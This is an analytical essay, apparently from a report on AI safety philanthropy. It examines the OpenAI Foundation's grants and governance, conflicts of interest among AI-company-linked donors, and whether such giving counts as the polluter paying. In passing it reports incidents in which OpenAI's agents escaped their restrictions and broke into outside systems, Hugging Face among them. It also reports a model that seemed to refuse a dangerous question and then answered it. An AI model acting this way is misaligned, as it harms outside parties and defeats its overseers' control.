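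Model safety is clearly AI safety work. Most of the biosecurity and cybersecurity work also qualifies, because advanced AI could make biological and cyber attacks much easier. Research on how chatbots affect children's learning is useful but doesn't usually concern the risk of a catastrophe. The $130 million is therefore an upper limit on how much of these early grants went to AI safety, and the amount for model safety could be far smaller.

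Altman has said that a "resilience-style approach" to safety is critical, according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm*. This approach works best for harms that society can survive and learn from. Cities that burned down could be rebuilt under stricter codes, but if people permanently lost control of an AI system, they might have no chance to write better rules afterwards. Resilience spending also rarely requires AI companies to slow down, which makes it an easy kind of safety work for OpenAI to support. Its advantage is that measures such as better air filtration or earlier detection of a new virus would help regardless of which company's model an attacker used or whether alignment research succeeds.

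The largest publicly known resilience grant is $17.2 million to SecureBio for a system to detect dangerous new pathogens. SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* describes an understanding with the foundation that the grant will not affect what SecureBio says about any company's models.

Several other safety commitments carry the OpenAI name but come from the company, not the foundation:

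- In September 2026 the company committed $1 billion to help essential services in the United States defend themselves against cyberattacks, partly by providing AI tools and training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This is separate from the foundation's $1 billion.
- It led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, as The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) reported. An investor hopes to get its money back, so this is not a donation at all.

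In a third case, it is less clear whether the foundation or the company paid. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The money probably came from the company, because the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that runs the fund, lists £5.6 million from "OpenAI" without mentioning the foundation.

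### Why no minimum payout applies

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity that is not a private foundation, so the 5% payout rule doesn't apply to it. If it did, the foundation, with assets of $167 billion, would have to spend more than $8 billion a year, eight times what it has promised.

A private foundation and its insiders can also usually hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock together, and the foundation must sell any excess within a few years. Such a foundation could hardly control OpenAI in the way the attorneys general approved. The OpenAI Foundation's tax status therefore protects its control of the company and exempts it from the payout requirement.

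To avoid being classed as a private foundation, a charity often has to show that enough of its income comes from the public. If the OpenAI Foundation relies on that test, it could find the test harder to pass once its OpenAI shares start paying dividends, because it receives so little in donations. Becoming a private foundation would force it to give money away faster and might make it lose control of the company, so its directors have a strong reason to avoid that.

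A minimum payout wouldn't guarantee useful grants. The Musk Foundation, a private foundation, gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, but more than three-quarters went to another nonprofit Musk had founded, as the Indonesian outlet JawaPos reported in *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026). A fixed minimum would at least prevent the OpenAI Foundation from holding nearly all its wealth indefinitely. At present, the only checks on this are its directors' judgement, public pressure and the general powers of the attorneys general.

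Cash may be a more immediate constraint. The foundation began 2025 with $14 million in cash, less than it awarded that year. Almost everything it owns is OpenAI stock, so it has to sell shares, borrow, or receive money from the company before it can make large grants. The lack of cash is a fair reason for a slow start in 2026, but a weaker reason not to schedule the $25 billion, since the foundation could plan regular share sales.

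### Donations by OpenAI's staff

OpenAI's employees also own a large part of the company, but they have had few chances to donate their shares. The November 2025 donation round, which came 18 months late, was open to current and former staff with vested equity. Employees had complained for years before the round, and the restructuring had removed some of the obstacles, according to Storyboard18.

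Some early employees received six-figure equity deals in 2019 and could give millions of dollars by 2025. At $483 a unit, a donation of 10,000 units was worth $4.83 million. Under Anthropic's older matching terms, a gift of that size would become $19.3 million. OpenAI has not announced a similar match.

There is no public total for the donations or list of the causes they supported. The donations were not matched, so the main financial incentive was the tax deduction, and OpenAI's staff probably gave a smaller fraction of their equity than Anthropic's staff have pledged. Donors also gained when the nonprofit's claim on profits fell, so part of what each of them gave may have belonged to that charity a month earlier.

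### One board with two jobs

The foundation's directors decide on its grants and oversee safety at OpenAI. When the recapitalisation took effect, Altman and all but one of the other directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research for language models, joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. His appointment followed several incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and broke into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). If he stays off the company's board, he also fills the second independent seat the attorneys general required, about seven weeks before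 their deadline.

Control of a leading AI company could easily do more for safety than grants. An outside researcher can find a dangerous flaw in a model and publish it, but the committee can block the model's release until the company fixes it. The committee can also see unreleased models and internal test results, which grantees usually can't. Even if the foundation spent $1 billion a year on safety, its grantees would have no comparable power over OpenAI. Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on the money, when it matters just as much whether OpenAI's product serves humanity.

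Christiano's reasons for joining support this view. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warns of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable, but believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". Given these fears, he would be unlikely to spend his time on the committee if he thought its power was only nominal.

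Legal power doesn't always work in practice, though. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Their successors know that a decision the staff and investors strongly oppose may be reversed within days. The agent incidents of 2026, which happened under the new arrangement, show that the committee's oversight had not yet made OpenAI's internal work safe. They don't prove that the committee was careless, since its clearest power is over releases and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

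The foundation's wealth gives its directors a further reason to be cautious about using their power. If the committee delayed an important model for a year and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the foundation would lose $14 billion, based on the year-end figures. That is about 14 times what it has promised to spend in a year and over 100 times its first round of resilience grants. Directors who care about curing Alzheimer's disease would know that the loss could leave much less money for it, and this could affect their judgement even if they are neither greedy nor dishonest.

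The attorneys general anticipated part of this problem when they required company directors to set aside shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. The foundation is itself a shareholder, so directors should disregard its losses too. But a director could sincerely believe that medical grants help AI benefit humanity, so protecting the money for them serves the mission. A director could also sincerely argue that delaying a model would let a less careful competitor get ahead. The rule does little to exclude either argument, and outsiders would struggle to tell either from ordinary concern for the share price.

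The foundation could weaken this conflict by selling shares. Its control comes from its right to appoint directors, so it could in principle sell much of its stake, invest the proceeds elsewhere and keep its authority over OpenAI. It would then have more cash for grants and less to lose from a delayed release. But it would miss any later rise in the price of the shares it sold, which a board hoping to spend far more than $25 billion might find hard to accept.

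More directors without seats on the company's board would also help. The current two are a small minority, and neither can force the others to accept a costly delay. Christiano writes that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's work is difficult to judge this way, because outsiders can see which models OpenAI releases but seldom learn what the committee asked for beforehand or what the company refused to do.

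## Whether the money sways donors and safety organisations

The OpenAI Foundation's directors oversee a company whose shares fund their grants. Many people in AI safety face a milder form of this conflict of interest. Anthropic's staff make decisions that affect the value of shares they have promised to charity, and organisations that scrutinise AI companies may soon get much of their money from those companies' employees. Transformer quoted an EA Forum commenter who warned that critics could portray such organisations as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

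### Which gifts safety organisations accept

METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI company employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies. It excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that in practice it followed much stricter limits than its written policy, and that it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. By November, METR was refusing every donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models).

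The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, has a rule much like METR's, but Epoch AI takes money from large AI companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that organisations that test AI models should be fairly paid for it, as in older and larger industries. Financial auditors, for example, charge the companies whose accounts they check. When SecureBio evaluates a model, the developer typically pays.

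| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses money, accepts free use of models | Refuses |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses | Refuses at present |
| Epoch AI | Accepts | Not stated |
| Apollo Research | Supports fair pay for evaluations | Not stated |
| SecureBio | Accepts payment for evaluations | Accepts |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MIRI | Not stated | No published policy in March 2026 |

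One reason for the variety is that charities have few models to copy. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, nonprofits have little comprehensive guidance on whether and how to accept gifts from the AI industry.

Even METR's rule has gaps, because it depends on where a donor works and ignores what she owns. A junior Anthropic engineer can't give METR $100, but Jaan Tallinn, whose Anthropic stake may be worth billions, can support it. METR lists recommendations by his Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funding sources. The distinction has some logic, because an employee might one day negotiate with METR over a test and Tallinn won't. But if the worry is that donors want Anthropic's share price to rise, Tallinn has far more at stake than the engineer. The rule also doesn't mention former employees, who may have kept their shares.

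METR also receives money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's. An Anthropic employee who gives to such a fund lets its managers choose the recipients, so her money could reach METR without breaking the rule as written. When a gift comes anonymously through a donor-advised fund, any charity with a rule like METR's has to rely on the donor's honesty.

Transformer reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. This rule would clearly exclude a reviewer that kept donated Anthropic stock, but it might allow one that got half its budget in cash from Anthropic's staff, even though that reviewer could have much more to lose by offending them.

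### Who paid the investigators of OpenAI's agents

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, was on contract to METR from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they can't be trusted. OpenAI paid nothing for the investigation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but it provided roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

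Redwood has depended heavily on one funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood in 2021, worth $9.42 million in total, and followed them with $10.7 million over 18 months. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Together these grants come to about $56 million.

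Coefficient's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, own no stake in OpenAI, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, and a nonprofit now holds their Anthropic shares. Moskovitz still had about $11 billion of his own in late 2025, and the couple's foundation had roughly another $10 billion. Coefficient could have paid for Redwood's work even if the Anthropic shares had been worthless.

The Anthropic link is also a poor reason to suspect that Redwood went easy on OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI compete, so a funder that wanted Anthropic's shares to rise would have had little reason to protect OpenAI. The same is true of METR's link to Anthropic through Tallinn. The links would matter more if Redwood or METR investigated Anthropic.

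Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding will rise and fall with those valuations. This is a reasonable worry about future grants, though it doesn't describe the money that has supported Redwood so far. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Coefficient invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, so Redwood's next grant could easily include Anthropic money.

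In this case, OpenAI had more influence through access than any donor had through money. It set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. It also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI also invited the researchers back twice and gave them more complete data after they pointed out gaps.

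Personal ties are also common, and a rule about gifts doesn't address friendships or former jobs. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, used to work at Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder. By late November, METR listed Greenblatt among its technical staff. Some critics within effective altruism have argued that poorly managed conflicts of interest help explain why Open Philanthropy gave Redwood so much money when Redwood was new.

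### Why pledged shares can bias selfless holders

An employee who promises her shares to charity gives up the private profit on them, but she still has a charitable reason to want a higher price. If an early Anthropic employee pledges 50,000 of her 100,000 shares and gets a three-for-one match, a $10 rise in the price adds $500,000 before tax to the value of the shares she keeps and $2 million to the value of the shares going to charity.

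Owning AI company shares may sway generous people more than selfish ones. Someone who already has $50 million can do little for herself with another $10 million, but a donor can always find more people to help, so each rise in the share price seems almost as valuable to her as the last. She may also be less suspicious of her motives, because wanting more money for malaria nets doesn't feel like greed.

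The sums promised across the company are large enough to matter in a decision about safety. The founders' pledge, the estimated staff pledges and match, and the Public Benefit Fund add up to about 3 billion shares, a sixth of Anthropic. If delaying a new model for safety reasons reduced the company's $1.5 trillion IPO valuation by 1%, the shares promised to good causes would lose about $2.5 billion, more than all the funders in Manifund's breakdown expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

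A selfless employee should still often prefer the delay. GiveWell estimates that its best charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so $2.5 billion could save about 500,000 people. The delay would save more lives in expectation if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 1 in 16,000. But nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so an employee who would rather release the model can honestly conclude that the delay achieves too little.

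One Anthropic employee has made what he calls a legally binding pledge of half his equity, and has argued in an online discussion that the pledge barely affects his judgement. He reasons that his colleagues have pledged far more than he has and many want to support the same causes, so he would have almost as strong a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if he had pledged nothing.

The arithmetic supports him. A $10 rise in the share price adds about $7.9 billion to the estimated staff pledges and match. If only 5% of that went to the causes he cares about, they would gain about $400 million. A pledge like the one above would add $2 million, or 0.5% of that. This assumes he cares equally about a grant no matter who makes it. Many people care more about money they direct themselves, so their own pledge would matter more to them.

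However, he concedes most of the original argument in his reply. If colleagues' pledges give him a reason to want a higher share price, they give the same reason to anyone who supports those causes, including an employee who has refused shares and a researcher at a charity that hopes for a grant. Discussion is unlikely to correct a bias that nearly all the participants share.

The employee also said he couldn't recall thinking about his equity when he argued internally for measures that would cost Anthropic money. Another participant objected that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee accepted that this was possible, but thought his friends, his job and the people around him biased him far more than his shares did. He may be right, and those influences would remain even if every employee gave up their equity.

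Owning shares can even help someone who argues for caution. Colleagues may take her more seriously if they know that the measure she proposes would cost her money as well. But outsiders are more likely to trust someone with no shares, since they can't easily tell which policies help the company and which harm it.

### Whether funders avoid groups that want a halt

A donor who owns AI shares could distort safety work by threatening to end a grant after criticism. There is little public evidence of such threats. Even without a threat, a charity might soften its criticism in the hope of more money. METR's account of its OpenAI investigation describes a similar pressure, although METR was worried about losing companies' cooperation, not donations.

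SecureBio's experience is more reassuring. In April 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was still considering its grant for SecureBio's pathogen detection work, and OpenAI was paying SecureBio's separate AI division to evaluate GPT-5.5. The division still published a critical assessment, which found that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave the answer in a slightly different form. The two divisions have separate leaders and budgets, and none of the grant can pay for AI evaluations. One critical report can't rule out subtler self-censorship, because outsiders don't know what SecureBio might have written if the foundation had offered nothing.

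Selection is harder to detect than threats or self-censorship. If donors mostly fund people who already agree with them, the field will drift towards the donors' opinions even if every grantee says exactly what it thinks. Transformer wrote that groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which want to halt the development of more powerful AI, would probably receive little Anthropic money. It quoted one commenter who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

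Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says this has already happened. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that it did so "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She doesn't say what the reasons were or offer documents showing the motive.

There was certainly a conflict of interest at the time. Moskovitz still owned his Anthropic shares, Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei. Elmore had good reason to be suspicious, but these facts don't show why the funder turned her down.

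Tuna's public statements suggest a different explanation. She told Forbes India that early accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear power "out of existence", and that more thoughtful rules might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. She also wants companies and countries to coordinate on the risks of AI. Someone with these views could support strict regulation and still see a campaign to stop AI development as a mistake. The couple fund policy advocacy and lobbying, so they aren't limited to research that companies find convenient.

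Coefficient has acknowledged that its preferences have a large effect on the field. According to Transformer, it said in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". This describes the problem fairly, but it doesn't answer Elmore's accusation.

Readers of Elmore's post offered more ordinary explanations. The funder might have doubted that public campaigns would work, or thought PauseAI US fell just short of its standard. Elmore replied that people in effective altruism reject a pause mainly to protect their access to AI companies. Both sides could be partly right, because a funder can sincerely believe that cooperating with companies achieves more than protest and still have formed that belief by spending years among their employees.

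Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, has argued for helping "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". He reasons that companies are more likely to adopt measures that require little sacrifice. Critics see motivated reasoning, since this approach also suits Anthropic's shareholders. Basing all safety funding on the approach would be a mistake, because some risks might require companies to slow down.

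PauseAI US had three staff and a projected yearly budget of $440,000 when Elmore wrote her post. Coefficient's September 2025 grant to FAR.AI, a technical research group, was $28.7 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. That is about $9.6 million a year, nearly 22 times PauseAI US's budget. But a research group with a large technical team can use far more money than a three-person campaign, so the difference in funding alone doesn't show bias. A better test would compare campaigns of similar size and quality that ask for regulation with those that ask for a halt. This would require information on rejected applications, which funders rarely publish.

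Tallinn's giving is better evidence, and it counts against the simplest version of the charge, that funders avoid groups that want a halt mainly because they own AI shares. He has a large personal stake in Anthropic, yet Elmore names the Survival and Flourishing Fund among her funders, and the fund also supports MIRI. Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer profit from Anthropic, yet Coefficient isn't among the supporters Elmore names. If the charge were right, Tallinn should be the one refusing. The funders' beliefs about AI seem to explain the difference better than their shareholdings do.

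This is only weak reassurance about future Anthropic money, because Tallinn isn't a typical AI shareholder. He feared AI long before he invested in it. Most of Anthropic's staff chose to build advanced AI, and someone who thought all such work should stop would probably not have applied. Staff donations are therefore likely to favour safety work that doesn't aim to stop AI development, even if no donor considers the share price.

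Hundreds of staff donors may also end up making similar choices. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, cites the writer Jasmine Sun, who spoke to dozens of Anthropic employees and found that when they talked about the IPO, they most often discussed where to give the stock in their charitable accounts. Colleagues who discuss their giving can catch each other's mistakes, but if they all rely on the same conversations and the same few advisers, their donations may resemble those of one very large funder.

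This should be testable from 2027, when staff can give away much more of their stock. If selection is strong, groups that call for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest of the field, while groups whose work the companies already use will grow faster. This pattern would not by itself show selection, because technical groups may also grow faster if they have more places to spend the money.

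### How well the safeguards work

Recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest steps out of a decision, works best when few colleagues share the conflict. Karnofsky could have left the 2017 decision on a grant to OpenAI to a colleague who didn't live with two OpenAI researchers. But if an Anthropic employee steps out of a decision because of her pledge, the colleague who replaces her has probably made one too, or hopes that the same charities will benefit.

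Pooled funds can separate donors from recipients. Many people pay in, a manager chooses the grants, and the recipients don't learn whose money they received. A donor then can't punish a charity for criticising her employer, and the charity has less reason to worry about any one person. But the manager still wants donors to return next year. If the manager and the charities know that most of the pool comes from Anthropic's staff, they can still wonder what those donors would like, even if the names are hidden. Pooling also does little about selection, because people choose funds whose managers share their views.

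A charity with several funders can more easily survive losing one. METR's *Why donate?* credits a wide range of independent donors with keeping its evaluations trustworthy. Donors' independence matters as well as their number. A charity with ten donors, six of them Anthropic employees, could lose 60% of its income if the share price collapsed or if one report offended all six. It would be safer with four donors who had different sources of wealth and different opinions, including some without AI shares.

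A cap on any one source sets a firmer limit if it counts all of a company's staff as one source. METR's old ceiling of just under half was high, since few charities could lose that much of their income without laying people off. A lower cap is safer but keeps the charity smaller. If an organisation limits Anthropic-linked money to 20% of its budget and raises $8 million from other donors, it can accept only $2 million from Anthropic's staff, even if they offer $50 million.

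Refusing money can also delay useful work. Jeff Kaufman, who runs SecureBio's detection division, estimates that turning down OpenAI-linked money would have delayed his project by about six months. If he had also refused money from Anthropic's staff and from Coefficient, he thinks he would probably have had to shrink the project drastically or choose less valuable work that other funders preferred. Strict rules therefore make most sense for organisations that judge AI companies, since a group that looks for new viruses in waste water has much less reason to hide anything from a donor at OpenAI.

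Once a donor-advised fund has sold the Anthropic stock a donor put in, the money available for grants no longer depends on the company's share price. The donor loses any further rise in the price but is protected if it falls. A charity that receives shares can do the same by selling them immediately.

Divestment is less effective for current staff because new shares keep vesting. Some people have suggested that AI companies pay staff who assess risks entirely in cash. That would remove their private interest in the share price, but if it also reduced their total pay, some good candidates might take jobs making models more powerful instead. Cash pay also wouldn't remove the charitable incentive that colleagues' pledges create. Removing that incentive would require the sale of a large part of the pledged stock, which a single donor can't bring about.

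Long grants with few conditions are a useful addition to these. A charity with three years of money in the bank can publish a report its funder dislikes and still have time to find another funder. FAR.AI's three-year grant gives it some of this protection, while an organisation that has to renew its funding every year has much less.

Rules about donations can't protect evaluators from losing access to the models they test. METR refused OpenAI's money and still needed the company's permission to enter the building, read the records and publish what it found. A law requiring AI companies to admit qualified evaluators would do more for METR's independence than a stricter gift policy.

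## Whether giving from AI wealth counts as the polluter paying

METR treats a donation from an Anthropic engineer as a threat to its independence. Under the polluter-pays principle, the same donation looks more like partial payment of an overdue debt that the engineer and her employer owe for the danger they are creating.

The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Companies that build advanced AI impose a risk on people who never agreed to it.
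2. Whoever imposes a risk on others owes the cost of reducing it.
3. Paying what you owe is not a gift.

If all three are true, AI shareholders who fund safety work are settling a debt. They deserve no more thanks than a factory owner who fits a filter because the law requires it. They also lose a donor's usual freedom to choose malaria nets over AI safety, or to stop giving next year.

### Do AI companies increase the total risk?

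AI companies clearly expose outsiders to some danger. For example, a test led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to take part. It is harder to tell whether a particular company makes the world more dangerous overall. Anthropic's founders have argued that other companies would build powerful AI anyway, and that a careful company has to work with the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe. If Anthropic lowers the total risk this way, it seems odd to make it pay as a polluter.

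The philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity (2021) studied a similar defence. They asked whether someone can make a dangerous action permissible by also reducing the danger by the same amount. They imagine motorboats that release a toxin into a river, which harms people downstream. A boater who releases 100 units and runs a machine that extracts 100 units leaves everyone's risk as it was, so nobody can complain that he endangered them. Another boater pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip and then goes boating himself. The river is no dirtier than it would have been, but Barry and Cullity think he has acted wrongly, because preventing someone else's pollution does not make up for one's own.

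Suppose that without Anthropic, the other AI companies would release 300 units of toxin into a river. Anthropic releases 60 units, but its example pushes the others to fit filters, and they now release only 200. The river holds 260 units instead of 300, so people downstream are safer. But Barry and Cullity would compare this with a river that holds only the other companies' 200 units. By that standard, Anthropic has added 60 units and can't excuse them by pointing to the 100 that the others cut.

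Brian Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, thinks this standard is too demanding in some cases. If the boater could either extract his toxin for $100 or pay Ned $100 to stay at home, Berkey sees little reason to condemn him for paying Ned, since he could have gone boating permissibly by extracting the toxin. But if no extractor exists, Berkey agrees that paying Ned does not justify going boating. Nobody may go boating in that case, and the boater would be using Ned's bad intentions to get permission for himself. AI is closer to this second case, because nobody can reliably remove the danger from a very advanced model.

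Berkey allows that one person's wrongful plans can sometimes justify someone else's actions. For example, a bystander may use force to stop a murder, but the justification comes from the victim's interests, not the bystander's. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's best defence is that it builds AI for the sake of the people whom other companies endanger. That might justify the work, but not the founders' getting rich from it. Their promise to give away 80% of their equity fits this defence fairly well, although each would still keep about $4 billion at the IPO price.

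It is also far from certain that Anthropic has lowered the risk. Tallinn thinks its arrival helped to ruin DeepMind's safer plan, even though he was one of Anthropic's first investors. Nobody can observe how the other companies would have behaved without Anthropic. A company that wants to avoid paying on the grounds that it lowered the risk should have to provide the evidence, since it profits if people believe that claim.

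### How much would a company owe?

People impose small risks on each other all the time without owing anything. In a later article, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity estimate that 50 years of driving in the United States shortens the lives of pedestrians under 20 by an expected total of about 80 hours. Most people accept such a risk for convenience.

The risk from AI could be far larger. If a company's work raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 10,000, that is about 800,000 expected deaths, or roughly 150 for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. Even if the increase were a thousand times smaller, each employee would account for about six years of lost life, hundreds of times the driver's 80 hours. Someone who is sure the company adds no risk will reject this calculation, but someone who sees even a small chance that it does can't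 dismiss the risk as similar to a driver's.

A regulator can charge a factory for each tonne of sulphur it emits, but charging an AI company for the danger a new model adds is much harder because nobody can measure it. Under the OECD's polluter-pays principle, public authorities decide what polluters must pay for, and none has done this for advanced AI as a whole.

AI companies may owe something even though no one has billed them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that institutions can turn a vague duty to help into a definite one by specifying who must help whom. Until an institution does that for AI risk, a company can pay almost any amount and claim to have done its part.

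Paying may not make the conduct acceptable either. An average American could offset more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for about $210, but *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) denies that this puts her in the same moral position as someone who never emitted it. Barry and Cullity view offsets more favorably, but most safety grants would not meet their conditions.

One condition is that the offset must protect the people the risk threatens. Barry and Cullity describe a boater called Greg, who pollutes one river and cleans another, and they doubt that he can justify harming one population by helping another. An AI shareholder who pays for malaria nets is in a similar position. Some of the children who get nets may be safer overall, because malaria was a bigger threat to them than AI, but everyone else is left with the added risk.

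The offset must also come in time. If carbon dioxide stays in the air for 1,000 years, offsetting it a year late leaves only about a thousandth of the harm. Barry and Cullity calculate that offsetting a lifetime's emissions this way reduces the expected harm from about six months of lost life to four hours. But an AI company may replace a model within a few years. If most of the danger from a model comes in the three years after its release, a one-year delay leaves a third of the danger in place. Lock-ups and donor-advised funds can together delay grants for much longer than a year.

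Finally, a company can't count something it already had to do. In one of the river examples, the people downstream pay a boater to extract 100 units of toxin, and he then releases 100 units of his own. Extracting the toxin was the job they paid him for, so his boating still puts them at risk. Anthropic's tests of its own models are partly like this. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' interests with the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. The OpenAI Foundation's grants have the same problem, since charity law already requires the foundation to use its assets for its mission.

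Barry and Cullity's rule about Ned has a strange result for safety grants. Like the extractor, a system that detects new viruses protects people no matter who caused the danger, so OpenAI could count it as an offset. But OpenAI couldn't count research that stops a competitor's model from helping to create a virus, even if it saved just as many lives, because that research prevents someone else's pollution. On Berkey's more sensible view, a company that may offset a risk in one way should get the same credit for an equally effective alternative.

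### Causing a risk and profiting from it

AI companies impose the risk, but individual shareholders do much of the giving. Whether shareholders also owe money for that risk depends on what creates the obligation to pay.

If the obligation to give comes from causing the risk, the founders owe a great deal, and early investors owe something because they funded the company's early work. Someone who bought shares from another investor probably owes nothing.

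Under the beneficiary-pays principle, by contrast, people who gain from a wrong owe something to its victims even if they didn't cause it. The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli relies partly on this idea in *The Problem With Discretionary Philanthropy* (2016). She argues that rich people gain when governments underfund schools and health care, because they pay less tax and can buy these services privately. She concludes that they have a duty to compensate the people who go without. She adds that someone can owe compensation without gaining anything, as when a person negligently injures a stranger.

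Different people owe money under the two principles. Moskovitz helped to pay for Anthropic's early growth and can no longer profit from it, so he owes something only as a cause of the risk. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund that bought Anthropic shares from FTX's estate, owes something only as a beneficiary. The founders owe money on both grounds.

The amount owed is easier to calculate under the beneficiary-pays principle, because it is natural to cap it at what the person gained, and gains on shares are easy to measure. The founders' pledge of a fixed percentage of their equity looks more like a payment under this principle than like a pollution charge. But the principle covers only gains that come from a wrong. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from useful products that may never hurt anyone, and it is impossible to say what fraction of the share price comes from risks the company shouldn't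 have taken.

Another weakness of basing the duty to pay on gains is that a company that loses money on a dangerous model would owe nothing. A principle meant to prevent harm should apply whether or not the harmful business makes a profit. So gains are at best a second reason to pay, in addition to responsibility for the risk.

### Can a debtor choose the cause?

Donors to charity normally decide how much to give and to whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this freedom with duties of justice, which leave little discretion, correspond to other people's rights, and can be enforced by law. Cordelli applies the contrast to wealthy donors: "Debtors cannot be choosers." A person who owes you money can't give it to someone else instead because she finds their work more inspiring.

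Cordelli wrote about public services, but her reasoning applies to anyone who owes repair. A donor's life history and personal attachments shouldn't influence where the money goes, and the recipients don't get to decide how it is used. The money should bring people as close as possible to where they would have been without the harm, starting with the most urgent needs. If Anthropic's founders owe money for AI risk, they would have to fund whatever reduces that risk most, even if they would rather fund medicine. The OpenAI Foundation's $100 million for Alzheimer's research may do enormous good, but it wouldn't compensate anyone for the risk that OpenAI imposes.

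However, a debt has a limit, and anything a donor gives beyond it is a gift. If a founder owed $2 billion and gave away $16 billion, he was free to do what he liked with the other $14 billion. So the claim that AI shareholders are only paying what they owe may be true of just the first few billion dollars they give. Nobody knows how much they owe, so the size of the gift is also unknown.

Berkey also argues, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, that people who wrong others have a special reason to put it right, but that stronger reasons can outweigh it. If the victims are unjustly well off, the wrongdoer may do better to spend the money on saving people from malaria in poor countries. Barry and Cullity are stricter about risks that someone can still avoid. They argue that people who could act safely can't justify acting dangerously by spending the money they save on other good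 causes.

The stricter view is more convincing for AI companies. They are still building more powerful models, and a catastrophe would also kill the children whom the malaria nets had saved, so they owe it to others to reduce the danger first and compensate later.

In *The Duties of Private Donors*, Cordelli describes private donors' duty as transitional, because public institutions should eventually take it over. Until then, she thinks wealthy people should also use political advocacy to bring about fairer institutions. An AI shareholder who accepts that she owes money should therefore want a law that makes her and her competitors pay. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, fits this view well, but the company's ban on lobbying with money from its Public Benefit Fund rules out such spending from that fund.

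### Five tests that separate a payment from a gift

Someone can owe money and give a lot away without paying the debt. Five questions help to tell the two apart:

- Does anything force the person to pay?
- Does the amount depend on the risk, or on how rich the person is?
- Who chooses what the money pays for?
- Who bears the cost?
- Does paying make risky conduct more expensive?

A tax on sulphur emissions is clearly a payment. The law enforces it, the bill grows with every tonne emitted, the government decides how to use the revenue, and the factory and its customers bear the cost. The owner can also save money by polluting less, which is the main point of the tax. The table shows how giving from AI wealth compares on each of these points.

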